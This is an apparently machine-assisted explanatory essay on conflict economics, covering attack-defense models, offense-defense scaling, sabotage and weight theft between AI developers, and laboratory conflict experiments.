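The article's Proposition 1 has the same formula for the defender. For the attacker, it has (E_D/4c_D)(1 − s)/s, without the square, which doesn't satisfy the article's equation (4).

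To check this, let E_D, c_A and c_D all equal 1. The defender's effort is then 0.276, and the printed formula gives an attacker's effort of 0.309. At these values the left side of equation (4) is 0.58 when it should be 1, so the attacker's last gun brings in only 58% of its cost and the attacker would gain by cutting back. With the corrected effort of 0.171, the left side is 1. The defender's condition also gives 0.171, so the error is in the final substitution, not in the model.

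The working paper that Chowdhury and Topolyan circulated in 2024 has the same formula. The repository record for their published article was last modified in October 2025 and lists no correction.

Correcting the algebra changes several of Chowdhury and Topolyan's conclusions. In the example, the attacker wins 38% of the time, while the printed formula gives 53%. The defender acquires more guns than the attacker only if c_D is below 2c_A, not 0.75c_A as the article states. The defender also spends more resources than the attacker, whatever the costs. Chowdhury and Topolyan wanted to show that a defender can outspend an attacker without being especially averse to losses, and the corrected algebra supports this more strongly than the original.

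Correcting the formula also overturns two other results. As the defender's guns become more expensive, the attacker acquires more guns until c_D reaches about 1.2c_A, and fewer after that. The article reports that it acquires fewer throughout. The attacker also always gains from a richer defender, whereas the article reports that it gains only if 2c_D is greater than c_A. The attacker can choose not to attack, so attacking can't leave it worse off on average, and its net gain is proportional to the defender's endowment.

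### Attackers who only attack

Chowdhury and Topolyan also find that a poor enough attacker puts its whole endowment into attack. With equal costs, this happens when the attacker has at most 17.1% of the defender's endowment. Suppose the defender has 100 units and the attacker has 10. The defender puts 23.2 into defense and produces 76.8. On average, the defender keeps 53.7 and the attacker takes 23.2, more than twice what the attacker could have produced.

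A richer attacker would use 17.1 units for attack and the rest for production. Any wealth beyond 17.1 units makes no difference to the defender, because it goes into output that nobody contests. Chowdhury and Topolyan compare the poorer attacker to small groups of bandits and to hackers who live by hacking, and the richer one to the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, who fought the government while running their own businesses.

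Under the printed formula, the attacker starts producing only when its endowment exceeds 30.9% of the defender's. Chowdhury and Topolyan therefore report a range, here between 17.1% and 30.9%, in which the model has no equilibrium with definite amounts of attack and defense. With the correct formula, the attacker starts producing above 17.1%, so the gap disappears. Chowdhury and Topolyan also state that the shape of the payoff functions guarantees an equilibrium, which suggests that there should be no gap.

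Their main real-world illustration is weaker than the theory. Ukraine spent 34% of its national income on its military in 2024 and Russia 7.1%, which they take as a sign that a defender can exert more effort than an attacker. But the model's prediction is about total spending, and by their figures Russia spent more, $149 billion to Ukraine's $64.7 billion. They suggest that foreign support gives Ukraine something like a cost advantage. That may be right, but the comparison then needs an estimate of the advantage's size, which they don't provide.

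### What a visible defense is worth

The simplified model can now give the value of moving first. When both sides choose at once, the defender spends (E/2)(1 − 1/√(1 + 4θ)) on defense. It also loses exactly that much to the attacker, because it stops adding defense when the cost of output forgone has caught up with the benefit of output saved. It therefore ends with

E / √(1 + 4θ)

The table compares this with the case in which the attacker sees the defense first. Its first row is the earlier example with 100 units and θ = 0.25, and attack is more effective in the other rows.

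| θ | Defense seen first: defense / attack / kept | Both at once: defense / attack / kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 / 0 / 80 | 14.6 / 12.1 / 70.7 |
| 1 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 27.6 / 17.1 / 44.7 |
| 4 | 50 / 12.5 / 25 | 37.9 / 14.8 / 24.3 |

At θ = 1, making the defense visible raises the defender's payoff by 5.3 units, from 44.7 to 50. The gain is largest, about 9.5 units, when θ is about a third. It is small when attack is very weak, because the defender loses little whether or not its defense is visible. It is also small when attack is very strong, because deterrence takes too many resources. At θ = 4 the gain is less than one unit.

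The defender spends more when the rival can see its defense, because each visible unit makes the attack smaller as well as protecting output from it. A developer whose security measures are invisible to outsiders therefore has less reason to invest in them, even if they would work equally well. To discourage attacks, it would have to convince a rival that its defense is strong without publishing details that would help an intruder, perhaps through an outside audit.

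The defender's preferred option may waste more resources overall. At θ = 0.25, deterrence through visible defense uses up 20 units, while hidden choices use up 26.8 between the two sides. Above a θ of about 0.68, deterrence uses up more than hidden choices do, and at θ = 1 the totals are 50 and 44.7 units. The defender still prefers deterrence there because it also saves what the attacker would have taken. Chowdhury and Topolyan mention a related result by Kolmar, who found that owners in a model of sequential attack and defense may have the wrong incentives to produce even when their property is perfectly secure.

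If the attacker commits first and the defender sees the size of the attack before choosing its defense, the defender keeps E/√(1 + 2θ), which is more than in either of the other cases. At θ = 1 it keeps 57.7 units. Both sides do better than when they choose at once. The attacker spends 7.7 units on attack instead of 17.1, because a larger attack would provoke a larger defense, and it nets 13.4 units instead of 10.6. This restraint is hard to make believable, since an attacker that has shown a small attack would like to add a hidden one. The result suggests that a defender may gain as much from good intelligence about its attackers, and the ability to respond, as from displaying its own strength.

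A visible defense may also divert the attacker to another target. In work by Bose and Konrad that Chowdhury and Topolyan summarize, several attackers face several defenders. When attackers can see the defenses, the defenders compete in spending because each tries to avoid being the weakest target. This competition disappears if the defenses are hidden. Part of one company's gain from a visible defense could then be another company's loss, so the gain in the table may overstate the benefit to an industry as a whole.

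### When both sides invest more

These calculations all treat θ as constant, so the share D/(D + θA) doesn't change if both sides double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many real conflicts the balance moves first toward the attacker and then toward the defender as both sides invest more. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

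Their main example is the search for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and that the software's developers and users do not, so nobody has fixed it. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D and repairs them. If the two searches are independent, the defender will have repaired a fraction D/N of the flaws that the attacker found. The attacker can expect to have

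A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all.

If there are 100 flaws and each side discovers 10, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws on average. If each side discovers 50, the attacker has 25, but this falls to 9 when each discovers 90 and to none when each discovers all 100. When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Because the number of flaws is finite, more thorough searches overlap more, and the defender repairs the flaws that both sides have found.

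Garfinkel and Dafoe use this model to examine the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that defenders do little to disarm attackers by searching for flaws, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same ones. In the model, this is true only at low levels of effort. When each side finds 10 flaws, the defender's search deprives the attacker of one on average, compared with 81 when each side finds 90.

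The same mechanism applies to an invasion. In a simple example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most 10 brigades from either side, and each defending brigade destroys two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has 10 brigades, the attacker sends all 10 to one point, loses 2 to the single brigade there, and gets 8 through. With 30 on each side, 12 get through. With 50 on each side, the defender has 5 brigades at every point, and none get through.

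When both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first because it has more to send through gaps in the defense. Later, the defender has enough to close the gaps. Closing them requires that the defender can cover every point of attack, and that a fully covered point is nearly impossible to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense fails the first requirement. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100. More investment on both sides keeps favoring the attacker, because interceptors can't form a solid wall around the ship.

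The software model leaves out flaws that programmers add during the search. If new flaws appear faster than the defender can find them, the defender never gets close to full coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider searches that aren't independent. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender at every level of effort. They concluded in 2019 that better automated tools could help either side in the short run, but would favor defense in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. AI models have since become much better at finding flaws, so the speed at which defenders find and repair them matters more now.

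The expected number of usable flaws can also understate the danger, since an attacker may need only one. Suppose an attacker has found five flaws, any of which would let it in. If the defender has repaired a random half of all flaws, the attacker can still get in about 97% of the time. That chance falls to 41% if the defender has repaired 90% of flaws, and to 5% if it has repaired 99%. Most of the benefit comes at the end of the search, so a developer that completes half of a thorough search gets much less than half the protection. The share of resources a developer needs for defense also depends on its production, because faster development usually means more new code and more new flaws.

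## When attack destroys or copies instead of seizing

Most of the conflict models so far assume that whatever the attacker takes, the owner loses. That assumption fits grain and land better than software. An intruder who gets in through an unrepaired flaw can corrupt a training run, so that nobody has the result, or copy a file of model weights and leave the owner with everything it had before.

Suppose a leading developer is at level 80, its rival is at level 40, and the rival's attack affects 20 units of the leader's work.

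| Attack | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Seizing | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Destroying | 60 | 40 | 1.50 | 20 |
| Copying | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 20 |

A rival that cares only about its own level has no reason to spend resources on sabotage, because sabotage leaves that level at 40. Sabotage makes sense only for a party that benefits when the other is weaker, such as a company trying to reach a market first or a state worried about the military balance. Copying harms the leader only if the leader cares about its lead. Neither point comes up in models of seizure, where each party cares only about how much it ends up holding.

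### Damaging a rival's chances

Economists have studied sabotage mainly among employees who compete for promotion. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey this work and define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. In one example, the owner of the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s employed salesmen who sold nothing and instead followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop, talking customers into canceling their orders. The survey also counts stealing a rival's information as sabotage, as in the Watergate break-in. For a developer's budget, it is better to treat theft separately, because stolen information can also raise the thief's own level.

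In the survey's basic model, each contestant chooses productive effort e and sabotage s. It receives a losing prize w for certain and an extra amount Δw if it wins, so its expected payoff is

w + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s)

where p is its chance of winning, which also depends on what the others do, and c is the cost of its effort. The contestant adds sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which is the rise in p multiplied by Δw. Sabotage therefore increases with the gap between winning and losing. Edward Lazear, who wrote one of the first models in 1989, advised firms to narrow the gap in pay between those they promote and those they pass over. The drawback is that people then also work less hard. In a race where the winner expects to take nearly everything, no organizer is there to narrow the gap.

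*Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) derives the effect of sabotage on productive effort when two equal contestants compete. Each contestant's performance is its own productive effort, minus the other's sabotage, plus luck. A unit of sabotage takes the same resources as a unit of productive effort and moves the gap in performance by the same amount. In equilibrium, each contestant therefore spends the same total as it would if sabotage were impossible. If each spends 50 units and puts 20 of them into sabotage, its productive effort falls to 30, and the other's sabotage cuts its performance to 10 before luck. Each still wins half the time. The model doesn't determine how contestants divide the 50 units, because both uses work equally well.

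This crowding out occurs only when productive effort and sabotage share one budget. If each had a separate cost, productive effort in the example would stay at 50 however much sabotage there was. Similarly, Minchuk finds in *Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts* that sabotage that directly lowers a rival's chance of winning doesn't change productive effort, whereas sabotage that makes the rival's effort more expensive does. A developer that assigns its own engineers to sabotage has one budget, while a state that uses an existing intelligence service is closer to having two, so its attacks may take almost nothing from its AI program.

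Sabotage usually reduces total welfare because it uses effort to destroy output. But Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in contests where ordinary effort is itself wasteful, such as lobbying, the prospect of sabotage may do good by discouraging that effort. Proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage have a related premise, that the projects would do harm.

### Few rivals, and the one in front

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied interest groups that can either promote their own case or damage a particular competitor's. The paper's main conclusion is that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. Weakening one rival also helps all the others, so the saboteur benefits less as the number of competitors grows.

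In the ratio form with m = 1, if there are two equal contestants, halving the rival's performance raises one's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, the same as doubling one's own. With three equal contestants, doubling one's own performance raises the chance from 33% to 50%, but halving one rival's raises it only to 40%. With ten, doubling one's own raises it from 10% to 18%, and halving one rival's raises it only to 10.5%. In theory, therefore, there should be the most sabotage in a race between two states, or between two companies well ahead of the rest.

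Konrad also found that the possibility of sabotage may raise total spending in a lobbying contest, so that the contestants use up more of the prize's value. In Amegashie's derivation, the total stays the same. The effect on total effort therefore depends on how the model represents sabotage. There is a simpler reason why each saboteur benefits less when there are more rivals.

There is some evidence against relying on group size for protection. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, ran an experiment based on Konrad's model. Participants sabotaged less in larger groups, as predicted, but in groups of three, four and five they sabotaged more than the equilibrium amount. However, each participant's sabotage hit all opponents at once, so the experiment does not cleanly test the benefit to bystanders.

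When there are at least three contestants, most models predict that the strongest will be the main target. A contestant that is sure one rival will outperform all the others needs to beat only that rival, so sabotaging anyone else would be wasted effort. Because of this, strong contestants may stay out of the contest altogether. In work by Gürtler and Münster that the survey describes, contestants hold back in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead and becoming the target later.

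Chowdhury and Gürtler think the most important remedy may be to keep contestants from learning who is ahead. This complicates the case for visible defense. A leading developer may want rivals to know that its security is strong but not how much it has to protect, and a display of expensive security could reveal both.

The leading contestant isn't always the best target for sabotage. When teams compete and their members depend on one another's work, a saboteur may do the most damage by concentrating on the other team's weakest member. Similarly, an attacker might do the most damage to an AI developer by targeting its weakest supplier. Sports data, which make up most of the field evidence, also suggest that sabotage is more common between contestants of similar ability, since there is little point in fouling an opponent who is certain to win or lose anyway.

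Almost none of this work includes defense. Chowdhury and Gürtler wrote in 2015 that economists had not studied defensive measures against sabotage, and that nobody had compared the sabotage models with models of attack and defense such as Grossman and Kim's.

### Weapons that damage the prize

In models of war, the parties usually want the thing that their weapons destroy. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, start from the standard choice between guns and butter and add damage that grows with the arms on both sides. Each party's expected income from a war is

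p × (Q − λD)

where p is its chance of winning, Q is total output, D is the damage done by a given quantity of arms, and λ is the destructiveness of the weapons. An extra unit of arms now has two costs, the output that its owner could have produced instead and the output that it destroys. Chang and Luo find that more destructive weapons lead both parties to arm less and leave both with higher incomes.

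Suppose each party has 100 units, m = 1, damage rises with the cube of each side's arms, and 40 units of arms destroy 5 units of output. In the standard model, each party would arm with 50 units and end with 50. With this damage, each arms with 40 units. Together they produce 120, the war destroys 10, and each can expect 55. If the same arms did twice as much damage, each would arm with about 36 and expect 57.

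Chang and Luo also find that parties who intend to settle arm more heavily than parties who intend to fight. Weapons do no damage if nobody uses them, so arming for a settlement uses up resources but destroys nothing. In the example, parties who expect to settle and split equally what a war would have destroyed each arm with 46 units and end with 54, slightly less than each would get by fighting.

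That conclusion depends on timing. If two parties had each armed for war with 40 units but could still talk before the fighting started, they could divide their output of 120 and get 60 each. Chang and Luo rule this out by having each party choose its arms at the same time as it chooses between war and settlement. When war destroys a fixed proportion of the prize, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume, settlement is always the better choice in a one-period model. Chang and Luo's result fits states that must commit to a strategy years before they see the outcome better than it fits rivals who can keep negotiating. If arms also protect their owner from damage, parties arm more for a settlement than for war only if the arms are better at doing damage than at preventing it.

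Sanders and Walia (2014), in *Endogenous Destruction in a Model of Armed Conflict*, apply the idea to territory and find that arming differs starkly from arming over a fixed prize. In a simple example, two parties fight over land worth 200, with m = 1. If their arms do no damage, each spends 50. If each unit of arms also destroys half a unit of the land's value, each spends 33 and the land ends up worth 167.

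All this restraint comes from wanting the prize intact. *Dynamic Model of Conflict with Endogenous Destruction* considers two countries that differ only in their motives. One wants a territory for ideological reasons and values it as much after the fighting as before, while the other wants it for its economic value. The second country holds back to avoid damaging the territory, so the first is more likely to win the war. A rival that only wants to slow a leading AI developer is like the ideological country because it loses nothing from the damage, while a rival that hopes to copy the developer's models has a reason not to wreck them first.

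### A leader's budget against a fixed threat

The following budget is an illustration, not a published model. A leader has R = 100 units, spends d on defense and reaches a level of R − d before any attack. The rival's own progress is F. Hostile effort of K = 10 units affects a fraction K/(d + K) of the leader's work, and the leader wants to maximize the ratio of its level to the rival's.

Under sabotage, the leader keeps (R − d) × d/(d + K), and the ratio is that amount divided by F. Since F only divides the whole expression, it has no effect on the best choice of d, which is

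d = √(K² + KR) − K

With these numbers the answer is about 23, however far behind the rival is. The leader builds 77 units and keeps 54.

Under copying, the leader keeps everything it builds, but the stolen fraction, q = K/(d + K), adds to the rival's level. The ratio is

(R − d) / [F + q(R − d)]

With s = √(K/F), this ratio is highest when d = (sR − K)/(1 + s). If the rival's own progress is 40, the best defense is about 27. If it is 10, the best defense is 45, because the same stolen work makes much more difference to a rival that has little of its own. With 45 units of defense, the leader builds 55 and the thief copies 10, which doubles the rival's level to 20, so the ratio is 2.75. With only 23 units of defense, the ratio would be 2.3.

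The two formulas imply that the leader should spend more on defense against copying than against equally strong sabotage whenever the best defense against sabotage would still leave it ahead of its rival. In the example, this holds whenever the rival's own progress is below 54.

These results depend heavily on what the leader wants. The table gives the best defense for other aims, along with the case of seizure.

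| What the leader maximizes | Sabotage | Copying | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own level | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Its lead, as a difference | 23 | 23 | 37 |
| Its lead, as a ratio, F = 40 | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| Its lead, as a ratio, F = 10 | 23 | 45 | 50 |

A developer that cares only about its own capabilities should spend nothing to prevent copying. One that measures its lead as a difference should treat copying the same as sabotage, because the gap narrows by the same amount whether the rival gains a unit or the leader loses one. The large figures for copying appear only when the leader measures its lead as a ratio. Governments and companies seldom state their aims this precisely, and people who disagree about how much a developer should spend on security may be disagreeing about which row of the table applies.

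Copying also limits how far ahead a leader can get by advancing faster. If the rival always copies a fraction q of the leader's level, its own level is at least q times the leader's, so the ratio of the leader's level to the rival's can never exceed 1/q. For example, if q is 20% and the rival has 10 units of its own, a leader at 100 faces a rival at 30, a ratio of 3.3. If the leader advances tenfold to 1,000, the rival reaches 210 and the ratio rises only to 4.8, just below the ceiling of 5. Cutting the copied fraction to 10% while the leader stays at 100 would raise the ratio to 5. Sabotage imposes no such ceiling, because a leader that loses 20% of its work still keeps 80% of any further progress, and the rival gains none of what is destroyed.

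The ceiling is higher if stolen work goes out of date. If the leader's level doubles every year and the thief's copy is always a year old, the copy is worth half as much as a current one, and the ceiling rises to 2/q. Faster progress does help the leader in that case. The leader also benefits if the thief lacks the computing power to run what it has copied.

Another assumption is that stolen work adds to the rival's own. But two developers may well have solved many of the same problems, and a stolen model may replace the rival's weaker one. If the rival ends up with the better of its own work and the stolen part, a leader facing a rival at 40 needs only 12 units of defense. That is enough to keep the stolen part from exceeding what the rival already has. The leader still needs 45 units against a rival at 10.

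Theft of model weights may also be all or nothing. Suppose the thief gets the leader's full level with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. A leader that maximizes its average ratio then spends only about 16 units on defense when the rival is at 40, and about 22 when the rival is at 10. The average is misleading because a large lead when the theft fails offsets having no lead when it succeeds. With 16 units of defense, the leader has a 38% chance of losing its lead completely, and a government that regards this outcome as a disaster would want much more defense.

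The main assumption about sabotage is that the attack can reach all the leader's work. If half of it is out of reach, for example in offline backups, the best allocation to defense falls from 23 units to about 13. Backups don't prevent copying, and each additional copy of a model's weights also has to be guarded.

### When the follower chooses its sabotage

A real rival chooses how hard to attack. Suppose the leader has ρ times the follower's resources, the follower divides its resources between production and sabotage, and each unit of sabotage offsets θ units of defense. The leader tries to maximize the ratio of its level to the follower's, and the follower tries to minimize it. If each side's chance of winning the race is proportional to its level, this ratio equals the leader's odds of winning.

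The follower adds sabotage until one more unit would reduce its own level by the same percentage as it reduces the leader's. The leader balances defense against production in the same way. Solving the two conditions together gives

leader's security share = θ/(2θ + ρ), leader's odds = ρ²/(ρ + θ)

The follower puts the same share of its endowment into sabotage as the leader puts into defense. With ρ = 2 and θ = 1, that share is 25%. If the leader has 100 units and the follower 50, the leader spends 25 on defense and the follower 12.5 on sabotage. The leader builds 75, loses a third of it and ends with 50, while the follower ends with 37.5. The leader's odds fall from 2 to 1.33.

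| θ | Security share and odds, ρ = 2 | Security share and odds, ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10%, 1.78 | 6%, 3.76 |
| 1 | 25%, 1.33 | 17%, 3.20 |
| 4 | 40%, 0.67 | 33%, 2.00 |

A leader with a larger resource advantage puts a smaller share of its resources into security, because the follower has less to attack with. The result was the opposite for copying by a thief with fixed resources, where a weaker rival called for more defense. When θ = 1, the leader needs at least 62% more resources than the follower to stay ahead.

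The leader gains nothing by making its defense visible in this contest because, unlike in the seizure model, the two sides' interests are directly opposed. The leader does best with 25 units of defense whether or not the follower sees them. Deterring an attack would take 50 units, which would leave the leader and the follower tied at 50 each. Deterrence is worthwhile only if the follower wants something besides the leader's failure, such as a high level of its own or safety from retaliation.

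The leader's disadvantage comes from assuming that only the follower can attack. If both can sabotage and θ = 1, each puts half its endowment into production. The leader spends 17 units on defense and 33 on attack, and the follower spends 17 on defense and 8 on attack. The leader ends with 33 and the follower with 8, so the leader's odds are 4 to 1, twice what its resources alone would give it. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005) has a similar reversal in its model of an elimination contest. In some cases only the ablest contestant sabotages, and that contestant may prefer a contest that allows sabotage.

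A leader that cares only about its odds would therefore prefer a sabotage war to a ban on sabotage, even though its own level drops from 100 to 33. If both sides had resources of 100, each would end with 25 and the odds would be even, the same as without sabotage. Equal rivals have the most to gain from an agreement to leave each other's projects alone, provided each can tell when the other breaks it.

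## Laboratory experiments on producing, defending and attacking

Economists have turned several of these models into games that volunteers, usually students, play for cash. The experimenter sets the endowments, the formula and the order of moves, so the values of m and θ are known. If players depart from the equilibrium, the reason must be how they make choices.

Abbink's 2012 survey, *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, found about fifteen self-described experiments on conflict. Economists have run many more experiments on contests over a fixed prize, like the lobbying contest over a license. Players in those contests regularly spend far more than the equilibrium amount. If people overspent as much when the prize came out of their own production, the models would understate how much rivals waste.

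### Dividing an endowment between production and arms

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 sessions with 279 people. Players were paired, and each divided an endowment between production and fighting. Across twelve treatments, the endowments ranged from equal to very unequal, m was either 1 or 4, and players either kept the same partner or changed partners every round.

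In the benchmark model, increasing m from 1 to 4 raises each side's arms from 50% to 80% of the average endowment, provided both endowments are large enough. Players fought more when m was 4. Overall, they fought somewhat less than predicted but stayed much closer to the equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, in which both sides put almost everything into production.

The paradox of power appeared only in the treatments where the model predicts it. But poorer players generally held something back, even when the model predicted they would put their whole endowment into fighting. Abbink points out that a player at this limit can err only by spending too little on fighting. A few careless or generous choices would therefore be enough to pull the average below the prediction. At m = 4, the model predicts spending at the limit whenever the poorer side has less than two-thirds of the richer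 side's endowment.

Players also showed signs of learning to cooperate. Their choices were further from the equilibrium when they kept the same partner, and further in the sixteenth round than over the whole session. When one player departed from the equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction. Even so, Durham and colleagues concluded that noncooperative behavior dominated.

Their players could not leave each other alone, because all output went into a common pool. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, added that option. If neither player spent anything on conflict, each kept its endowment. Otherwise a lottery weighted by conflict spending picked a winner, who decided how much of the loser's output to take. Each of 76 players played ten rounds with changing opponents and ten with the same opponent. A selfish winner would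 take everything, so in equilibrium selfish players would each spend half their endowment on conflict, as in the benchmark with m = 1.

Players who kept the same opponent spent considerably less on conflict, because some pairs stopped fighting, often after heavy fighting at the start. To reach peace, a player first had to become vulnerable by spending less, and had to refrain from taking a defeated opponent's output. Lacomba and colleagues' formula for a player's best reply shows why such restraint helps. If each player expected the other to take only half the loser's output after a victory, each would spend a third of its endowment on conflict instead of half, even if it planned to take everything when it won.

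In two other versions of the game, the loser could destroy some of its own output. When players faced changing opponents, this option could lower conflict spending and leave players with more overall. Chang and Luo's model of destructive weapons has a similar result, but in that model the fighting itself causes the destruction.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when winning once makes it easier to win again. In an experiment by Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), players could cooperate to create a benefit, and a contest for political power determined how they divided it. Cooperation broke down quickly when the current holder of power had an advantage in the contest. This fits Mehlum and Moene's model of struggles for political power.

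### When the attacker sees the defense

In Carter and Anderton (2001), *An experimental test of a predator-prey model of appropriation*, the defender moves first, as in Grossman and Kim's model. The attacker sees the defense before dividing its endowment between production and attack, and only the defender's output can be taken. The game lasts eight rounds.

Carter and Anderton used three values of θ because the model predicts a different outcome for each. The attacker should not attack at the lowest value, should put its whole endowment into attack at the middle value, and should put in only part of it at the highest.

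In the simplified model of defense and attack, a more effective attacker can also attack with fewer units. Suppose the defender has 100 units and the attacker has 10. Up to a θ of about 0.67, the defender does best to deter the attack, which takes as many as 40 units. Just above that value, the defender keeps more by accepting some theft than by deterring it. It cuts its defense to 20 units, and the attacker, which had not been attacking, attacks with all 10. Once θ passes about 14, the attacker can take most of the output with fewer units and gains more by producing with the rest. At θ = 25, it attacks with 8 units and takes 40 of the 50 that the defender produces.

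The players' choices were close to these predictions. More than half of all outcomes matched exactly, and in the final rounds more than two-thirds did. Anderton and Carter (1997) report in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* that most of the movement toward the prediction came in the first several rounds. Attackers chose the best reply to the defense they saw 86% of the time. Defenders, who had the harder task of working out how the attacker would respond, chose correctly 65% of the time.

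Accounts differ on whether players kept the same opponent. Abbink describes fixed pairs, but Anderton and Carter describe their design as repeated single play, which suggests a new opponent each time. If opponents did change, players deterred attackers they had no history with, so reputation can't explain the result.

This is good evidence that people will refrain from attacking when a defense they can see makes attack unprofitable. It is weaker evidence that real defenders will choose the right amount of defense, since a third of the choices were wrong even in a game with known payoffs.

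### Ten people who can produce or prey

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, studied groups of ten. In each round, every player chose whether to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between production and defense, while predators did nothing but prey on producers. (The study appeared in a journal in 2005.)

Write P for the number of predators per producer, and D for the ratio of defense time to production time among producers. The producers together keep the share D/(D + θP) of their output, and the predators divide the rest equally. A person's income is then

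producer: D / [(D + θP)(1 + D)]

predator: θ / [(D + θP)(1 + D)]

The two formulas differ only in the numerator, so producing yields more than preying when D is above θ and less when D is below θ, regardless of the number of predators. In an equilibrium with both producers and predators, D must therefore equal θ. The producers' best defense against a given number of predators is D = √(θP), so P must also equal θ. Producers then spend the share θ/(1 + θ) of their time on defense, and the same share of the population preys.

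With θ = 3.4, that share is 77%. But because the groups had only ten members and players chose defense in steps of ten percentage points, the equilibrium is 70% defense and seven predators. At that equilibrium, a predator would earn 60 cents per round and a producer 41 cents. Neither would gain by switching, since a producer who switched to preying would earn 38 cents and a predator who switched to producing would earn 57 cents.

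Before choosing a role, each player forecast the number of predators and the average level of defense. Players who then chose to produce had to defend at the level they had forecast. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Type A" and "Action 1." Three groups played for thirty rounds, and the table gives their averages over the last ten. The table also includes three groups that played another version, in which an extra player, called the agent, set the level of defense for all producers.

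| | Defense | Predators out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| **No agent: predicted** | 70% | 7 |
| Group 1 | 70% | 7.1 |
| Group 2 | 29% | 8.5 |
| Group 3 | 68% | 6.8 |
| **Agent sets defense: predicted** | 80% | 0 |
| Group 1 | 79% | 0.4 |
| Group 2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| Group 3 | 78% | 1.2 |

Without an agent, defense averaged 56%, well below the prediction, but the shortfall came almost entirely from one group. In rounds 8 and 30, nobody in that group produced, so nobody earned anything. The same happened in the first round of another group. These rounds were not equilibria, because one person could have earned up to 14 cents by switching to producing.

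The payoffs help explain why defense stayed low in the second group. With eight other predators and average defense at 30%, preying paid 46 cents and producing paid 13. Raising average defense to 80% would have increased a producer's income only to 27 cents. Duffy and Kim suggest that players may have paid less attention to defense because choosing the wrong role cost them more. In this group, players who preyed were making the best reply to their own forecasts 98% of the time, compared with only 12% for players who produced.

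The badly defended group still earned about 15% more in total than it would have in equilibrium, because its few producers spent most of their time producing. Predators took nearly all of that output, so total output can be a poor measure of how secure producers are.

Most players switched between roles. Over the last ten rounds, 11 of the 30 always preyed and only two always produced. Those two were in the groups that came close to the prediction. One of these two players put about 90% into defense, which made up for other producers who defended too little. Duffy and Kim think that a core of regular producers may keep such a group from collapsing, although three groups are too few to establish this.

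### When one person sets the defense

The agent moved first and chose how much time every producer had to spend on defense. The agent couldn't reverse the choice, and the other ten saw it before deciding whether to produce or prey. The agent earned the same as a producer.

Producing earns more than preying only if defense exceeds 77%, so the lowest level that deters everyone is 80%. All ten then produce and earn $1.20 each, compared with an average of about 54 cents in the equilibrium without an agent. With no predators and no defense, each would earn $6, but anyone could then earn far more by preying.

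The agents took about ten rounds on average to find the deterrence level. Over the last ten rounds they set defense at 79% on average, and fewer than one player in ten preyed. On eight occasions an agent who had already used 80% tried 70%, below the deterrence level, and each time four to eight players turned to preying. The agents said in interviews afterward that they had hoped everyone would keep producing, so that they could lower defense step by step.

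Duffy and Kim see this as evidence for the state's role in preventing producers from leaving defense to others. Their design doesn't quite show that, because every producer's payoff depended on the average defense, so no producer could earn more than the others by defending less. Adding the agent also changed two things at once, since one person now decided for all producers and the potential predators now saw the defense before they chose. Without an agent, everyone chose at the same time, so even a perfect agreement among producers could not have deterred anyone within a round.

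Visibility alone might therefore account for much of the improvement. An experiment in which producers chose their own defense and then displayed it would test this. It would also bear on whether AI companies need a government to set their security or only a credible way to show it. Duffy and Kim propose a different variation, in which the agent recommends a level of defense but can't enforce it.

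Other experimenters have dropped the fixed order of moves. In work by Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson that Abbink describes, six players earned an endowment in a quiz and could then buy offense or defense, or attack one another, at any time. Players realized between 14% and 71% of the possible earnings, depending on the session. Some groups learned to cooperate, while others got worse. When Adam C. Smith, David Skarbek and Wilson let players form groups and talk to one another, earnings did not change significantly, but there were few sessions and the results again varied widely. The close fit between theory and behavior in the structured games may depend on their structure.

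### Fixed attackers and defenders

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues have run many experiments in which one player can only attack and the other can only defend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise it gets nothing. Both players lose whatever they spend on the conflict. *Peaceful Alternatives to Asymmetric Conflict* (Reddmann, 2024), a doctoral thesis supervised by De Dreu, reviews these experiments.

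Defenders in these experiments spend more than attackers and are more likely to spend anything at all. Attacks succeed only about 30% of the time, but attackers still earn substantially more than defenders because they spend less and nobody can take what they keep.

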